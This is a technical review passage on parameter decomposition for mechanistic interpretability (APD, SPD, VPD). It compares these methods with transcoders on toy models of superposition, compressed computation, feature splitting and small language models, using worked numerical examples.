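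Braun and colleagues concede that components are better thought of as steps in the network's algorithm than as representations of properties. Their example is a layer that applies the same linear map to every input. Its single component is always active, so the corresponding property is that of being an input.

Similarly, in the language model, the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 and the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329 together direct attention to the most recent tokens. They are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions, so describing the inputs that use them would be almost uninformative, whereas "attends to recent tokens" explains what they do. Other subcomponents are easiest to describe by their output. For example, one MLP subcomponent is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other cases.

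Some properties are easy to describe but hard to guess in advance. *Targeted Recovery* reports a subcomponent that is active on indentation in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but not on indentation in Python. Someone looking only for "indentation" would have missed the restriction to CSS.

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how often the inputs have something recognisable in common. They showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one intruder on which it wasn't, then asked the model to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. They measured activity by causal importance and chose intruders with similar activation densities. For comparison, they ran the same test on the latents of ordinary (per-layer) transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also contribute to the outputs of later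 MLPs.

The result depended heavily on the cutoff. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's scores improved greatly and became competitive with those of transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output. VPD scored better than transcoders trained on the model's final output, which is closer to how VPD is trained. The cutoff is defensible because it hardly changes the prediction loss. But the improvement also means that a subcomponent's very weak uses, which the definition might have to count, make its feature less coherent.

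Cao and colleagues got a much worse result for VPD on larger models. They decomposed one MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and tested 200 components per method. VPD scored 0.20, no better than guessing, while their own method scored 0.62. VPD's components also overlapped more. For an average pair, the tokens on which both were active made up 44 percent of the tokens on which at least one was, compared with 3 percent for their method. Also training VPD to reproduce the matrix's own output narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

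The comparison shows that a trained VPD decomposition can have components with no recognisable features. It doesn't show that VPD must fail at this scale, because it covered only one matrix and VPD usually needs careful tuning for each new model. Intruder detection tests only whether a language model can recognise a common theme. A low score is evidence that the features found aren't useful, but it doesn't prove that the mechanisms are wrong, because the mechanism-first definition allows features that nobody can interpret.

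### Directions in activation space

Many researchers want a feature to correspond to something they can find in the activations. A rank-one subcomponent gives them two directions, a read vector in the activations entering the matrix and a write vector in the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues describe a component by these two vectors and the inputs on which the network uses it. If one component's write vector has a large inner product with a later component's read vector, and the network uses both on the same inputs, the first can pass information to the second.

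A subcomponent's read vector may differ from the direction along which the network stores a property. Suppose the network stores property A along (1, 0) and property B along (0.6, 0.8). A subcomponent that reads along (1, 0) gets 1 from A but also 0.6 from B. If it reads along (1, −0.75) instead, it gets 1 from A and nothing from B. This second read vector detects A better, but it points 37 degrees away from A's direction. In superposition, a mechanism may therefore identify a feature correctly even though its read vector doesn't match the direction that represents the feature in the activations.

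The definition also leaves out information that the network represents but doesn't use. Suppose a small classifier can recover some property from the activations, but no later computation depends on that property. The mechanism that wrote this information can be removed without changing the output, so its importance is 0 and the property isn't a feature. Excluding the property is reasonable when the goal is to explain the output, but it is a serious omission when the goal is to learn what information the model has, particularly if the model might use that information on inputs outside the data studied.

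Barez and colleagues begin with the activations. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept and whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Information with no causal role would fail this test too. But their definition needs a concept to start from, so it is less useful for discovering features that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer because, as they note, a structure found for a concept may be only one of several representations of it.

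### Rewriting what a feature triggers

A more direct test is to change what a mechanism does and see whether the network's behaviour changes only where the feature is present. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and "=)". They found six subcomponents in the MLP output matrix of layer 2 that activate on the first character of an emoticon and little or not at all elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They edited one of them, 2.mlp.down:2359, to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", forming a surprised face.

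They kept the read vector *v* and replaced the write vector *u*. The final matrix of the language model, the unembedding matrix, has one direction for each token, and moving the residual stream along that direction raises the token's score. With *û*<sub>o</sub> as the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

$$W'=W-(u+\alpha\hat{u}_o)v^\top$$

Here *α* is the strength of the edit. The new write vector, −*αû*<sub>o</sub>, has a minus sign because the inner product of *v* with the activations is negative on emoticons. If the inner product is −4 and *α* is 3, the subcomponent adds 12*û*<sub>o</sub>.

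A clean edit of this kind needs a subcomponent whose activation is also low outside its feature, which the definition doesn't require. The edited model has no importance predictor to switch the subcomponent off, so the new write vector takes effect wherever the activations have a nonzero component along *v*, even where the original subcomponent was unimportant. The emoticon subcomponent meets this condition, but 1.attn.q:308 doesn't, because its activation is large on copula verbs in general.

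For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which add a trainable low-rank matrix to an existing weight matrix, on the same MLP matrix. They used either 10 or 947 examples, each consisting of a token on which the subcomponent was important and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after the central token and penalised changes to the other predictions. They then compared how much each method changed the predictions elsewhere for a given probability of "o".

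The adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, the setting they were trained on, but worse on the rest of the dataset. The adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, so better edits may be possible. They recorded the probability of "o" only on tokens where the subcomponent was important, so the experiment doesn't show whether the subcomponent's feature includes all emoticons or only some.

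Goodfire's *Paper Summary* concludes from the edit that VPD finds real computational machinery, though it concedes that the edit performs worse than fine-tuning. This conclusion is too strong, because the adapters made the same change more cleanly without identifying any existing mechanism. A precise edit therefore doesn't by itself prove that a mechanism has been found. The manual edit is better evidence in another respect, because Bushnaq and colleagues predicted its effect from their interpretation of the subcomponent and made it without further training.

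*Targeted Recovery* describes a stricter version of this test in a larger, 12-layer model. The experiment swapped and rescaled the write vectors of subcomponents specific to the numpy and pandas prompts, leaving the read vectors unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", the reverse of the usual abbreviations. Its predictions on most other text barely changed. This result is more convincing than a successful removal because the decomposition hadn't been trained for swaps, though the task involves only two short memorised phrases.

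In August 2026, a follow-up from Goodfire, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained only the strength of one subcomponent in the four-layer model to destroy the model's ability to predict German. With about four German tokens of training data, this reduced the model's German predictions to the level of random guessing while increasing the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters throughout the model needed 32 tokens. The comparison favours the subcomponent because the decomposition and the search for a suitable label had already used German text.

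The most successful version of the edit left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, even though the subcomponent's automatically generated label mentioned only German. The texts on which the subcomponent was active suggested that the label was wrong because the feature was broader than "German". The damage to Italian was the first evidence of this.

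## Superposition in models whose mechanisms are known

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so researchers can't check a method's output against it. Toy models are small enough for researchers to work out beforehand which mechanisms a method should find. The main toy models for APD and SPD were also meant to involve superposition, so they help show whether decomposing the weights resolves the puzzle of superposition or only moves it from directions to weights.

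### Five features in a plane

The simplest case comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses a list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to restore the original:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each input number is the strength of one feature, usually 0 and otherwise between 0 and 1. The matrix *W* compresses the list, and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) expands it again. The bias *b* is a list of constants. With five features and two dimensions, the columns of the trained matrix often form a regular pentagon. If each column has length 1, the matrix is

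$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

Neighbouring columns have an inner product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring columns have an inner product of −0.81. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The compressed vector is (1, 0), and the transpose turns it into (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The last four numbers are interference. A bias of −0.31 on every output cancels the two positive ones, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. The output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the value for the first feature is too low, but the values for the absent features are correctly zero.

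Braun and colleagues propose one mechanism per column. The component for the second feature, for example, keeps the second column and sets the others to zero:

$$Z_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.31\\0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second component has rank one, reads the second input and writes along the second column of *W*. The five components sum to *W*. When only the first feature is present, removing the other four components changes the expanded vector to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but the output is still (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Partially removing them also leaves the output unchanged, because it only shrinks the interference, which the bias and the ReLU already eliminate. The strict condition therefore holds exactly whenever a single feature is present.

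The singular value decomposition can't find these five parts, because its write directions must be perpendicular to one another and a plane can contain only two such directions. For the pentagon, both singular values are about 1.58, so the decomposition doesn't determine a unique pair of directions. If we choose (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two pieces are the rows of *W*, and representing four of the five features takes both pieces. Parameter space has ten dimensions, one for each entry of *W*, and the five components are perpendicular there because no two of them are nonzero in the same entry.

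But interference returns when several features are present together. Suppose the first and third are both present at strength 1. The compressed vector is (0.19, 0.59), and the expanded one is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). After the bias and the ReLU, the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). This is zero for both features that are present and positive for the second, which lies between them. Removing the second component would change its output from 0.31 to 0, so the strict test counts that component as needed even though its feature is absent. By the mechanism-first definition, the component's feature is then "the second feature, or both of its neighbours at high strength". If each feature is present independently in one input in a hundred, this pair occurs in one input in ten thousand. The neat match between components and features therefore depends on the features being rare.

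It also depends on the bias, which does much of the filtering. APD and SPD treat all biases as a single component that is active on every input, rather than decomposing them. Braun and colleagues note, however, that each column's mechanism should strictly include its own entry of *b*.

### How well the methods recover the columns

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the five-feature model and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. For each column of *W*, they found the component whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. They averaged the cosines of the angles between the paired columns and the ratios of their lengths. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same measures for SPD.

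| Model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees, so even APD found almost exactly the right directions. Its components were too short, and Braun and colleagues suspected that interference contributed to this alongside the simplicity penalty. The network's output contains some interference, and each component can help reproduce it by including small amounts of the other columns. The cosine score wouldn't reflect these small amounts, because it compares only one column of each component.

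APD was also hard to train on the five-feature model. It worked only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions on the decomposed model instead of the target network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blamed the strong interference between five features sharing only two dimensions. The larger model was easier, which is mildly encouraging for bigger networks.

SPD started with 20 subcomponents on the five-feature model. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues got the same result with different random seeds. SPD also recovered the columns when the researchers inserted an identity matrix between the compression and expansion steps, a variant on which APD failed.

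### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The pentagon model stores features but computes very little with them. Braun and colleagues designed the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons as a test of computation. Each input *x*<sub>i</sub> lies between −1 and 1 and is usually 0, and the correct output is

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

The network places each input along its own fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and reads the output along the same direction. The stream already carries *x*<sub>i</sub>, so the single MLP only needs to add ReLU(*x*<sub>i</sub>). The MLP has 50 neurons, and the trained network handled all the functions about equally well, apparently by using each neuron for several of them. Its error was lower than that of an obvious alternative strategy, which is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the others.

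Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on rare inputs than superposition should. Their experiments didn't settle the question.

Components can be compared with the network by how much each neuron contributes to each function. A neuron's contribution to function *i* is the strength with which it reads input *i* multiplied by the strength with which it affects output *i*. For each function, APD found a component that used mostly the same neurons as the network did. A perfect match would be undesirable, because the contributions measured in the network include interference from the other functions.

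The removal test described earlier broadly supports APD's result, although some components also carried part of a second function. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, each important for one input. These subcomponents didn't carry parts of second functions, and their neuron contributions were closer to the network's than those of APD's components.

Other versions of the network spread the same kind of computation over several layers. The two-layer version has 25 neurons in each layer. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions than in the single-layer network. SPD found 100 subcomponents in each input matrix, one for each function. APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers, but in a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions, SPD again found one subcomponent per function in each layer's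 input matrix.

SPD's results on multi-layer models varied with the random seed, unlike its results on the pentagon model. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions also tended to be slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain why. The good runs show that SPD can find mechanisms that span several layers, but a researcher who didn't already know the mechanisms might not recognise a bad one.

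### The disputed output matrix

APD and SPD decomposed the matrix that carries the neurons' activations back to the residual stream differently. APD split it into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these subcomponents formed a single part of rank 50, which was the whole matrix. In the multi-layer networks, the corresponding part spanned all the output matrices.

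In the pentagon, the same matrix can count as five parts or as one, depending on whether a bias and a ReLU follow it. Suppose the transpose of *W* is treated as a separate matrix and split into five pieces, one per output. With the bias and the ReLU, an input with only the first feature needs only the first piece. Without them, the intact network outputs (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) for that input, while the first piece alone gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a squared error of 1.5. The input now needs all five pieces. A split into two perpendicular pieces is better, because no input needs more than two. Most inputs need both, so the two pieces form a single part of rank two.

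The output matrix in the compressed-computation network is like the pentagon without the ReLU, since no nonlinear function follows it to remove small interference. If the network's output includes this interference, a decomposition that accurately reproduces the output must include it too.

A decomposition that tolerates more error can leave out the interference and be much shorter. With the settings used earlier (*C* = 1,024 and *α* = 8), an input with one active function takes 26 bits to describe if each of APD's components has rank one in both matrices. SPD's answer takes 18 bits for the input subcomponent and 410 for the rank-50 part. SPD also produced about one output subcomponent per function when the importance penalty was stronger, but its reconstruction error was then high. The APD and SPD answers therefore reflect different compromises between accuracy and length.

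Bushnaq and colleagues consider APD's answer a mistake caused by a poor choice of *k*. They have good reasons to prefer SPD's decomposition. It reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they say it fits better with a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time. But they write that they were originally unsure whether the correct answer was one part or many. For this matrix, the "known" mechanism was a hypothesis that they settled using SPD itself, so SPD's agreement with it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

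The rank-50 part is also always active, so, like the linear layer discussed earlier, it has no informative feature.

### Whether the network computes in superposition

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues raised a stronger objection by tracing the trained network's advantage to an unintended feature of its design.

The 100 random directions in the residual stream aren't exactly perpendicular. Their inner products *o*<sub>ij</sub> have a typical size of about 0.03. When the network reads output *i* from the stream, it therefore picks up a little of every other active input as well as *x*<sub>i</sub>. To produce the correct answer, the MLP has to add

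$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}o_{ij}\,x_j$$

The second term mixes the inputs, which gives the network an easier way to reduce its error. Computing 50 functions and ignoring the other 50 gives an average squared error of about 0.083 per active input, and the trained network reached about 0.06. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing term, the trained network no longer beat the 50-function strategy. With small mixing terms, its advantage grew with the size of the term.

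To test whether the mixing term only helped the network find a clever solution during training, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the term and then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the 50-function strategy. They also found that the neurons' directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by the mixing term. Weights calculated directly from this term, without training, showed a similar relation between error and the amount of mixing, although Bhagat and colleagues report that these weights didn't reach as low an error as the trained network. They haven't fully explained how the network works, but they provide strong evidence that its advantage doesn't come from computing 100 functions in superposition.

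Both decomposition methods nevertheless found about 100 pieces in the input matrix, which doesn't contradict Bhagat and colleagues. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Each direction therefore has a read vector whose inner product is 1 with that direction and 0 with the other 99. As a result, any matrix acts on these inputs exactly like a sum of 100 rank-one pieces, one per direction, regardless of what the network computes. When an input has only one active number, removing the other 99 pieces changes nothing. Recovering the pieces shows that the search works but provides little evidence about superposition.

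Braun and colleagues wrote the weights of one model in the APD paper by hand, so its mechanisms are known in a stronger sense than those of the paper's other models. The model approximates four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons spread over two layers for each, and four control inputs determine which functions contribute to the output. Each neuron is used for only one function, so the model doesn't test computation in superposition. APD found approximately the right components, but small changes in its settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the run they show.

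In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a better test model by removing the path that caused the mixing and training the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power favours spreading errors over all the functions. For example, errors of 1 on one function and 0 on another total 1 under either rule, but errors of 0.75 on both total 1.13 when squared and only 0.63 when raised to the fourth power. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well with fourth powers, whereas with squared errors it learned half and ignored the rest.

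Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to several sets. The output matrix approximately reverses the mapping from inputs to neurons. When they moved activations from one input's neurons to another input's equally large set, the network's strongest output was always the second input's. They plan to test whether APD and SPD recover this known mechanism.

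*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the whole debate as one about how a trained network reads its features back out. The output matrix does this reading, so it will probably be the more interesting part of the planned test. The input matrix must again have a trivial split with one piece per input, because each input arrives separately. The output matrix has to separate 100 overlapping patterns on 50 neurons, with no nonlinear function after it. By the pentagon argument, an accurate decomposition of the output matrix should find one part of rank 50, while one that tolerates more error may find 100 parts.

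### Interference between weights

For networks with several layers, the best guide is theory. *Circuits in Superposition 2* constructs a large network by adding together the weights of many small circuits. From the second layer on, each weight matrix is

$$W=\sum_t E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

Here *w*<sub>t</sub> contains the weights of circuit *t*, *U*<sub>t</sub> reads the circuit's activations from the neurons it shares with other circuits, and *E*<sub>t</sub> writes the result to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. Each term is a component. The components sum exactly to the network's weights, but removing inactive ones only approximately preserves the network's output.

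The size of the error depends on the number of circuits *T*, the number active at once *z*, the width of each circuit *d*, and the width of the network *D*. In layer *l*, from the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons per layer and each circuit is 10 neurons wide. If circuits didn't share neurons, 1,000 would fit. If there are 25,000 circuits and two are active at once, the formula gives an error of about 0.22 in the second layer and 0.5 in the sixth, relative to a signal of 1. The error depends on the total number of circuits because idle circuits also contribute noise.

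Parameter decomposition solves the counting problem because parameter space has room for a separate component for each mechanism, even when several mechanisms share a neuron. In the construction, the circuits together must have fewer weights than the network. Adler and Shavit prove a related limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, computing *m* features requires at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* parameters. For 10,000 features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 300 neurons and 92,000 parameters. A network can therefore compute many more features than it has neurons, but these results give no reason to expect more mechanisms than weights.

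Interference remains as an interaction between components. A transcoder removes it with its own threshold, which sets small latent activations to zero. In APD, a component whose only effect is slight interference gets a low attribution, so the description leaves it out. The interference is still in the network, and someone has to decide how much of it an explanation may ignore. In the pentagon model, the ReLU makes this decision easy for most inputs. In the compressed-computation network, the decision determines whether the output matrix has about 100 parts or one.

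In larger models, interference can be hard to distinguish from useful connections. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in a small language model whose intended connections and interference overlap in strength, so a strength cutoff can't separate them. They note that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate them in a model where the interference is known. The fourth-power network would be a natural first case, but it has only one hidden layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that the largest errors appear from the second layer on. Linsefors, a coauthor of that paper, reports a preliminary experiment that fits this prediction. Toy networks with one computational layer connected each circuit to only a few neurons when their inputs were noisy, but not otherwise. A convincing test would therefore need a network with at least two layers, or one that receives noisy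 inputs.

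## Feature splitting and the geometry of features

In the compressed-computation network, the number of parts in the output matrix depends on how much interference an explanation may ignore. In dictionaries of activations, it depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. Leask and colleagues give an example from earlier work. A small sparse autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had separate latents for letters, digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

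Feature splitting makes it harder to describe what the weights do. Braun and colleagues point out that more latents mean more connections between them, even if the layer that connects them is very simple. Doubling the size of the dictionaries on both sides of a layer quadruples the number of possible connections, although the layer stays the same.

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary capture new information instead of splitting existing latents. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information and the reconstruction now included it twice. These latents were useful only as replacements for existing ones.

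### Splitting a linear map

Braun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer that only applies a linear map. A transcoder trained on this layer can keep improving its score by adding narrower latents. Braun and colleagues make the argument in words, so the figures here and in the next example are illustrative calculations, not published results.

The identity map in two dimensions is a simple linear map that outputs every vector unchanged. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and point in all directions equally often, and the transcoder may use only one latent per input. It approximates the map best when its latents are evenly spaced around the circle and each input activates the nearest one.

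| Latents in the dictionary | Latents active per input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.003 |

Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. The latents keep getting narrower, but no mechanism in the layer corresponds to any of them.

If two latents could be active at once, four would be enough to reproduce every input exactly. The limit on active latents therefore causes the splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generalizes this result, showing that splitting is unavoidable when the reconstruction has to be accurate and a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that may be active together. The number of latents needed rises steeply with the dimension. Halving the angle between an input and its nearest latent takes twice as many latents in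 a plane, but about 500 times as many in ten dimensions.

The same paper proposes a remedy that still decomposes activations. Its autoencoder represents each feature by a small subspace instead of a single direction, and limits the number of active subspaces. A two-dimensional feature counts once toward that limit, so there is no reason to split it. Goodfire also acknowledges that some newer dictionary methods have shown promise in reducing splitting. Parameter decomposition is therefore not the only possible solution, but its developers claim that it avoids the problem in principle.

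### Why the same trick fails on the weights

A transcoder's latents only have to approximate a layer's outputs, whereas parameter components have to sum to its weights. Braun and colleagues conclude that the best APD decomposition of a *d*-dimensional linear map would be a single *d*-dimensional component, because with additional components the sum would no longer match the map's weights.

To see what goes wrong, try to turn the 16-latent dictionary into a decomposition of the identity. Let each piece read and write along the direction of one latent. Opposite directions give the same matrix, so the 16 latents become eight pieces, with directions 22.5 degrees apart. For an input along one of these directions, the matching piece alone returns the input unchanged. But together the eight pieces give

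$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}v_kv_k^\top=4I$$

which is four times the identity map, *I*.

One way to correct the sum is to divide every piece by four. The matching piece then supplies only a quarter of the output, and the other pieces supply the rest. Only the piece perpendicular to the input contributes nothing, so the input needs seven pieces. A split into a horizontal and a vertical piece never needs more than two.

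The other way is to keep the eight pieces at full strength and add a remainder of −3*I*. Removing the remainder along with the seven other pieces leaves the right output, so the weak removal test would accept this decomposition. But the strict test also covers the case where the remainder stays and only the seven other pieces go. The output is then

$$x-3x=-2x$$

which is twice as long as it should be and points the opposite way. Random masks reveal the fault too, as they did in the similar example with four directions.

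The correct sum is therefore not enough to prevent splitting, so Bushnaq and colleagues base their argument in the VPD paper on the removals, which also rule out the lookup table.

For a layer that is exactly linear, with no nonlinear function after it, using more rank-one pieces than input dimensions never reduces the number of pieces an input needs. An idle piece must contribute exactly zero, so its read vector is perpendicular to the input. If there are more pieces than input dimensions, some read vectors are linear combinations of the others. We can discard those pieces and adjust the write vectors of the rest to keep the sum the same. The remaining read vectors don't change, so no input needs more pieces than before.

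This argument limits the number of pieces to *d*, but it doesn't always lead to the single component that Braun and colleagues describe. If every input lies along one of *d* independent directions, the map divides into *d* pieces and each input needs only one of them. Within that limit, the data can therefore determine how a linear map divides.

A nonlinear function after the layer removes this limit because it can filter out errors. In the pentagon model, the bias and the ReLU allow the expansion matrix to have five pieces even though it has only two input dimensions. The extra pieces reflect how the network works. The removal test is still needed to distinguish such pieces from invented ones, but it can do so only to the extent that the decomposition passes it. VPD's language-model decomposition passes it only partly, so the theoretical argument needs experimental support.

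The argument doesn't cover the method of Cao and colleagues, since they require neither the sum nor the removals. Under their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, so some parameter decompositions can split features. They mention the opposite problem in their decomposition of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One attention head had a component for any token that follows a name, but they would have preferred a more specific one, such as one for tokens after "John".

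### An identity matrix in a toy model

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the claim by placing an identity matrix in the middle of the toy model of superposition:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b)$$

In the version with five features and two dimensions, when a single feature is present, the vector entering the identity matrix lies along one of five directions. By splitting the computation into five latents, one for each direction, a transcoder could use only one latent at a time. A faithful parameter decomposition needs two rank-one pieces because the identity matrix has rank two, and nearly every input uses both.

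SPD found seven pieces in total, the five columns of *W* and two pieces that summed to the identity matrix. The surplus subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. In the version with 40 features and ten dimensions, SPD split the identity matrix into ten pieces. APD failed on this model, although its developers had been the first to argue that parameter decomposition avoids splitting.

The experiment supports the argument in the case where the argument is strongest. The layer is exactly linear, the network is tiny, and Bushnaq and colleagues knew the right number of pieces beforehand.

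The spurious splitting that SPD produced in the compressed-computation network is a separate problem. It came from strengthening the importance penalty, not from adding subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues, in their post announcing VPD, attribute it to a mathematical bug, SPD's slightly negative masks.

### Giving VPD more room

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on the four-layer language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition, so the largest run had about 156,000 available. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens. The accuracy of the reconstruction and the number of subcomponents needed per token also stayed about the same.

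By contrast, when Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes. They report the same difference between VPD or SPD and the dictionary methods in every model they have decomposed, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

The flat count is good evidence that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because the researcher allows more, which removes one arbitrary choice. However, equal counts don't show that the runs found the same subcomponents, since two runs could each use 7,000 and divide the matrices quite differently.

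Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compared the directions of write vectors. For each latent or subcomponent in a smaller run, they looked for counterparts in a larger run whose write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. Having more than one counterpart suggests that the larger run has split the original. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of latents had more than one counterpart in the larger transcoder. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7 percent of subcomponents had more than one counterpart in the largest run.

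This comparison is weaker than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often lack even one close counterpart. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and the same capacity, the best match for a subcomponent's write vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. With a threshold of 0.5, many subcomponents would have no counterpart, so few could have several. VPD's low figure for splitting may partly reflect differences between runs rather than an absence of splitting.

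The count depends on how "in use" is defined. By another criterion, an average importance above one in a million, the main decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that many subcomponents occasionally have tiny, meaningless importances, which makes any cutoff hard to choose. They prefer to plot the average importances and look for a sharp gap between the subcomponents in use and the rest.

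A flat count also doesn't show that the level of detail is right. Goodfire describes larger autoencoders as showing a model's behaviour at different resolutions, without converging on a "true" decomposition. In VPD, the penalties largely set the resolution. In the capacity experiment, the level of detail stayed steady as the number of available subcomponents changed. To find out how far the network itself determines the level of detail, one would also have to vary the penalties over a wide range and see whether the count stays the same.

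### Why "Einstein" lies near physics

Splitting concerns how many directions a dictionary contains. Why those directions lie where they do is a separate problem. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives both as reasons to look for mechanisms in the weights instead.

Superposition explains why a network would keep feature directions far apart, since this limits interference, but not why any particular pair would be close together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the exact positions carry further information, which is probably very important for the network's computations. Its main example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle in order. Superposition doesn't explain the order, because shuffling the days would leave the same seven directions and the same total overlap.

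The "Einstein" example comes from Leask and colleagues, who trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of another. The second autoencoder rebuilt the "Einstein" direction from more general directions, including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. A dictionary with "Einstein" as a basic unit does not show this structure.

Braun and colleagues propose that the "Einstein" direction points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, for physics, Germany and fame, which read along three perpendicular axes. If all three should process "Einstein" equally, its direction must be (1, 1, 1), up to length. If only the physics and fame mechanisms should process another physicist, that physicist's direction is (1, 0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity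 of 0.82 because they share two mechanisms. The decomposition would contain only the three mechanisms, with no separate "Einstein" mechanism, unless the network also had machinery for facts about Einstein alone.

A similar explanation could work for the days of the week. If a network has a mechanism that turns each day into the next, it can use the same rotation, a seventh of a circle, for all seven days, provided that they are arranged in order around a circle. Most other arrangements would need a more complicated mechanism.

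Braun and colleagues proposed their explanation without testing it, and no work published up to late 2026 appears to have tested it since. An obvious test is to check whether latents with similar directions activate the same subcomponents. But a positive result would be weak evidence, because a subcomponent that reads strongly along one direction also reads fairly strongly along nearby directions. Two directions might be close for some other reason, such as appearing in similar texts, and share mechanisms because they are close.

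A better test would be to train two small networks on the same inputs, but require only one of them to process two properties in the same way. If the explanation is right, the directions for the two properties should be closer together in that network than in the other.

Cao and colleagues come closest to such a test with an example from the seventh-layer MLP of GPT-2 small. Features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox interact strongly with one component of the MLP's input matrix. That component interacts with a component of the output matrix that is active in news contexts generally and writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. Several specific features therefore share a mechanism, as the explanation requires. But Cao and colleagues didn't examine whether the shared mechanism accounts for the positions of the NBC and Fox directions. Their method also ties each component to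 a feature of the activations from the start, so it can't independently explain how those features are arranged.

Cao and colleagues used separately trained autoencoders to check whether components and the features they affect have related meanings. A language model scored each pair from 1 (different) to 3 (similar), and they subtracted the average score for random pairs. Their own components scored 1.02 in GPT-2 small, 0.30 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.61 in Qwen-3-8B, while VPD's scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. If these figures are representative, VPD's components in the larger models aren't yet meaningful enough to explain why one feature lies near another.

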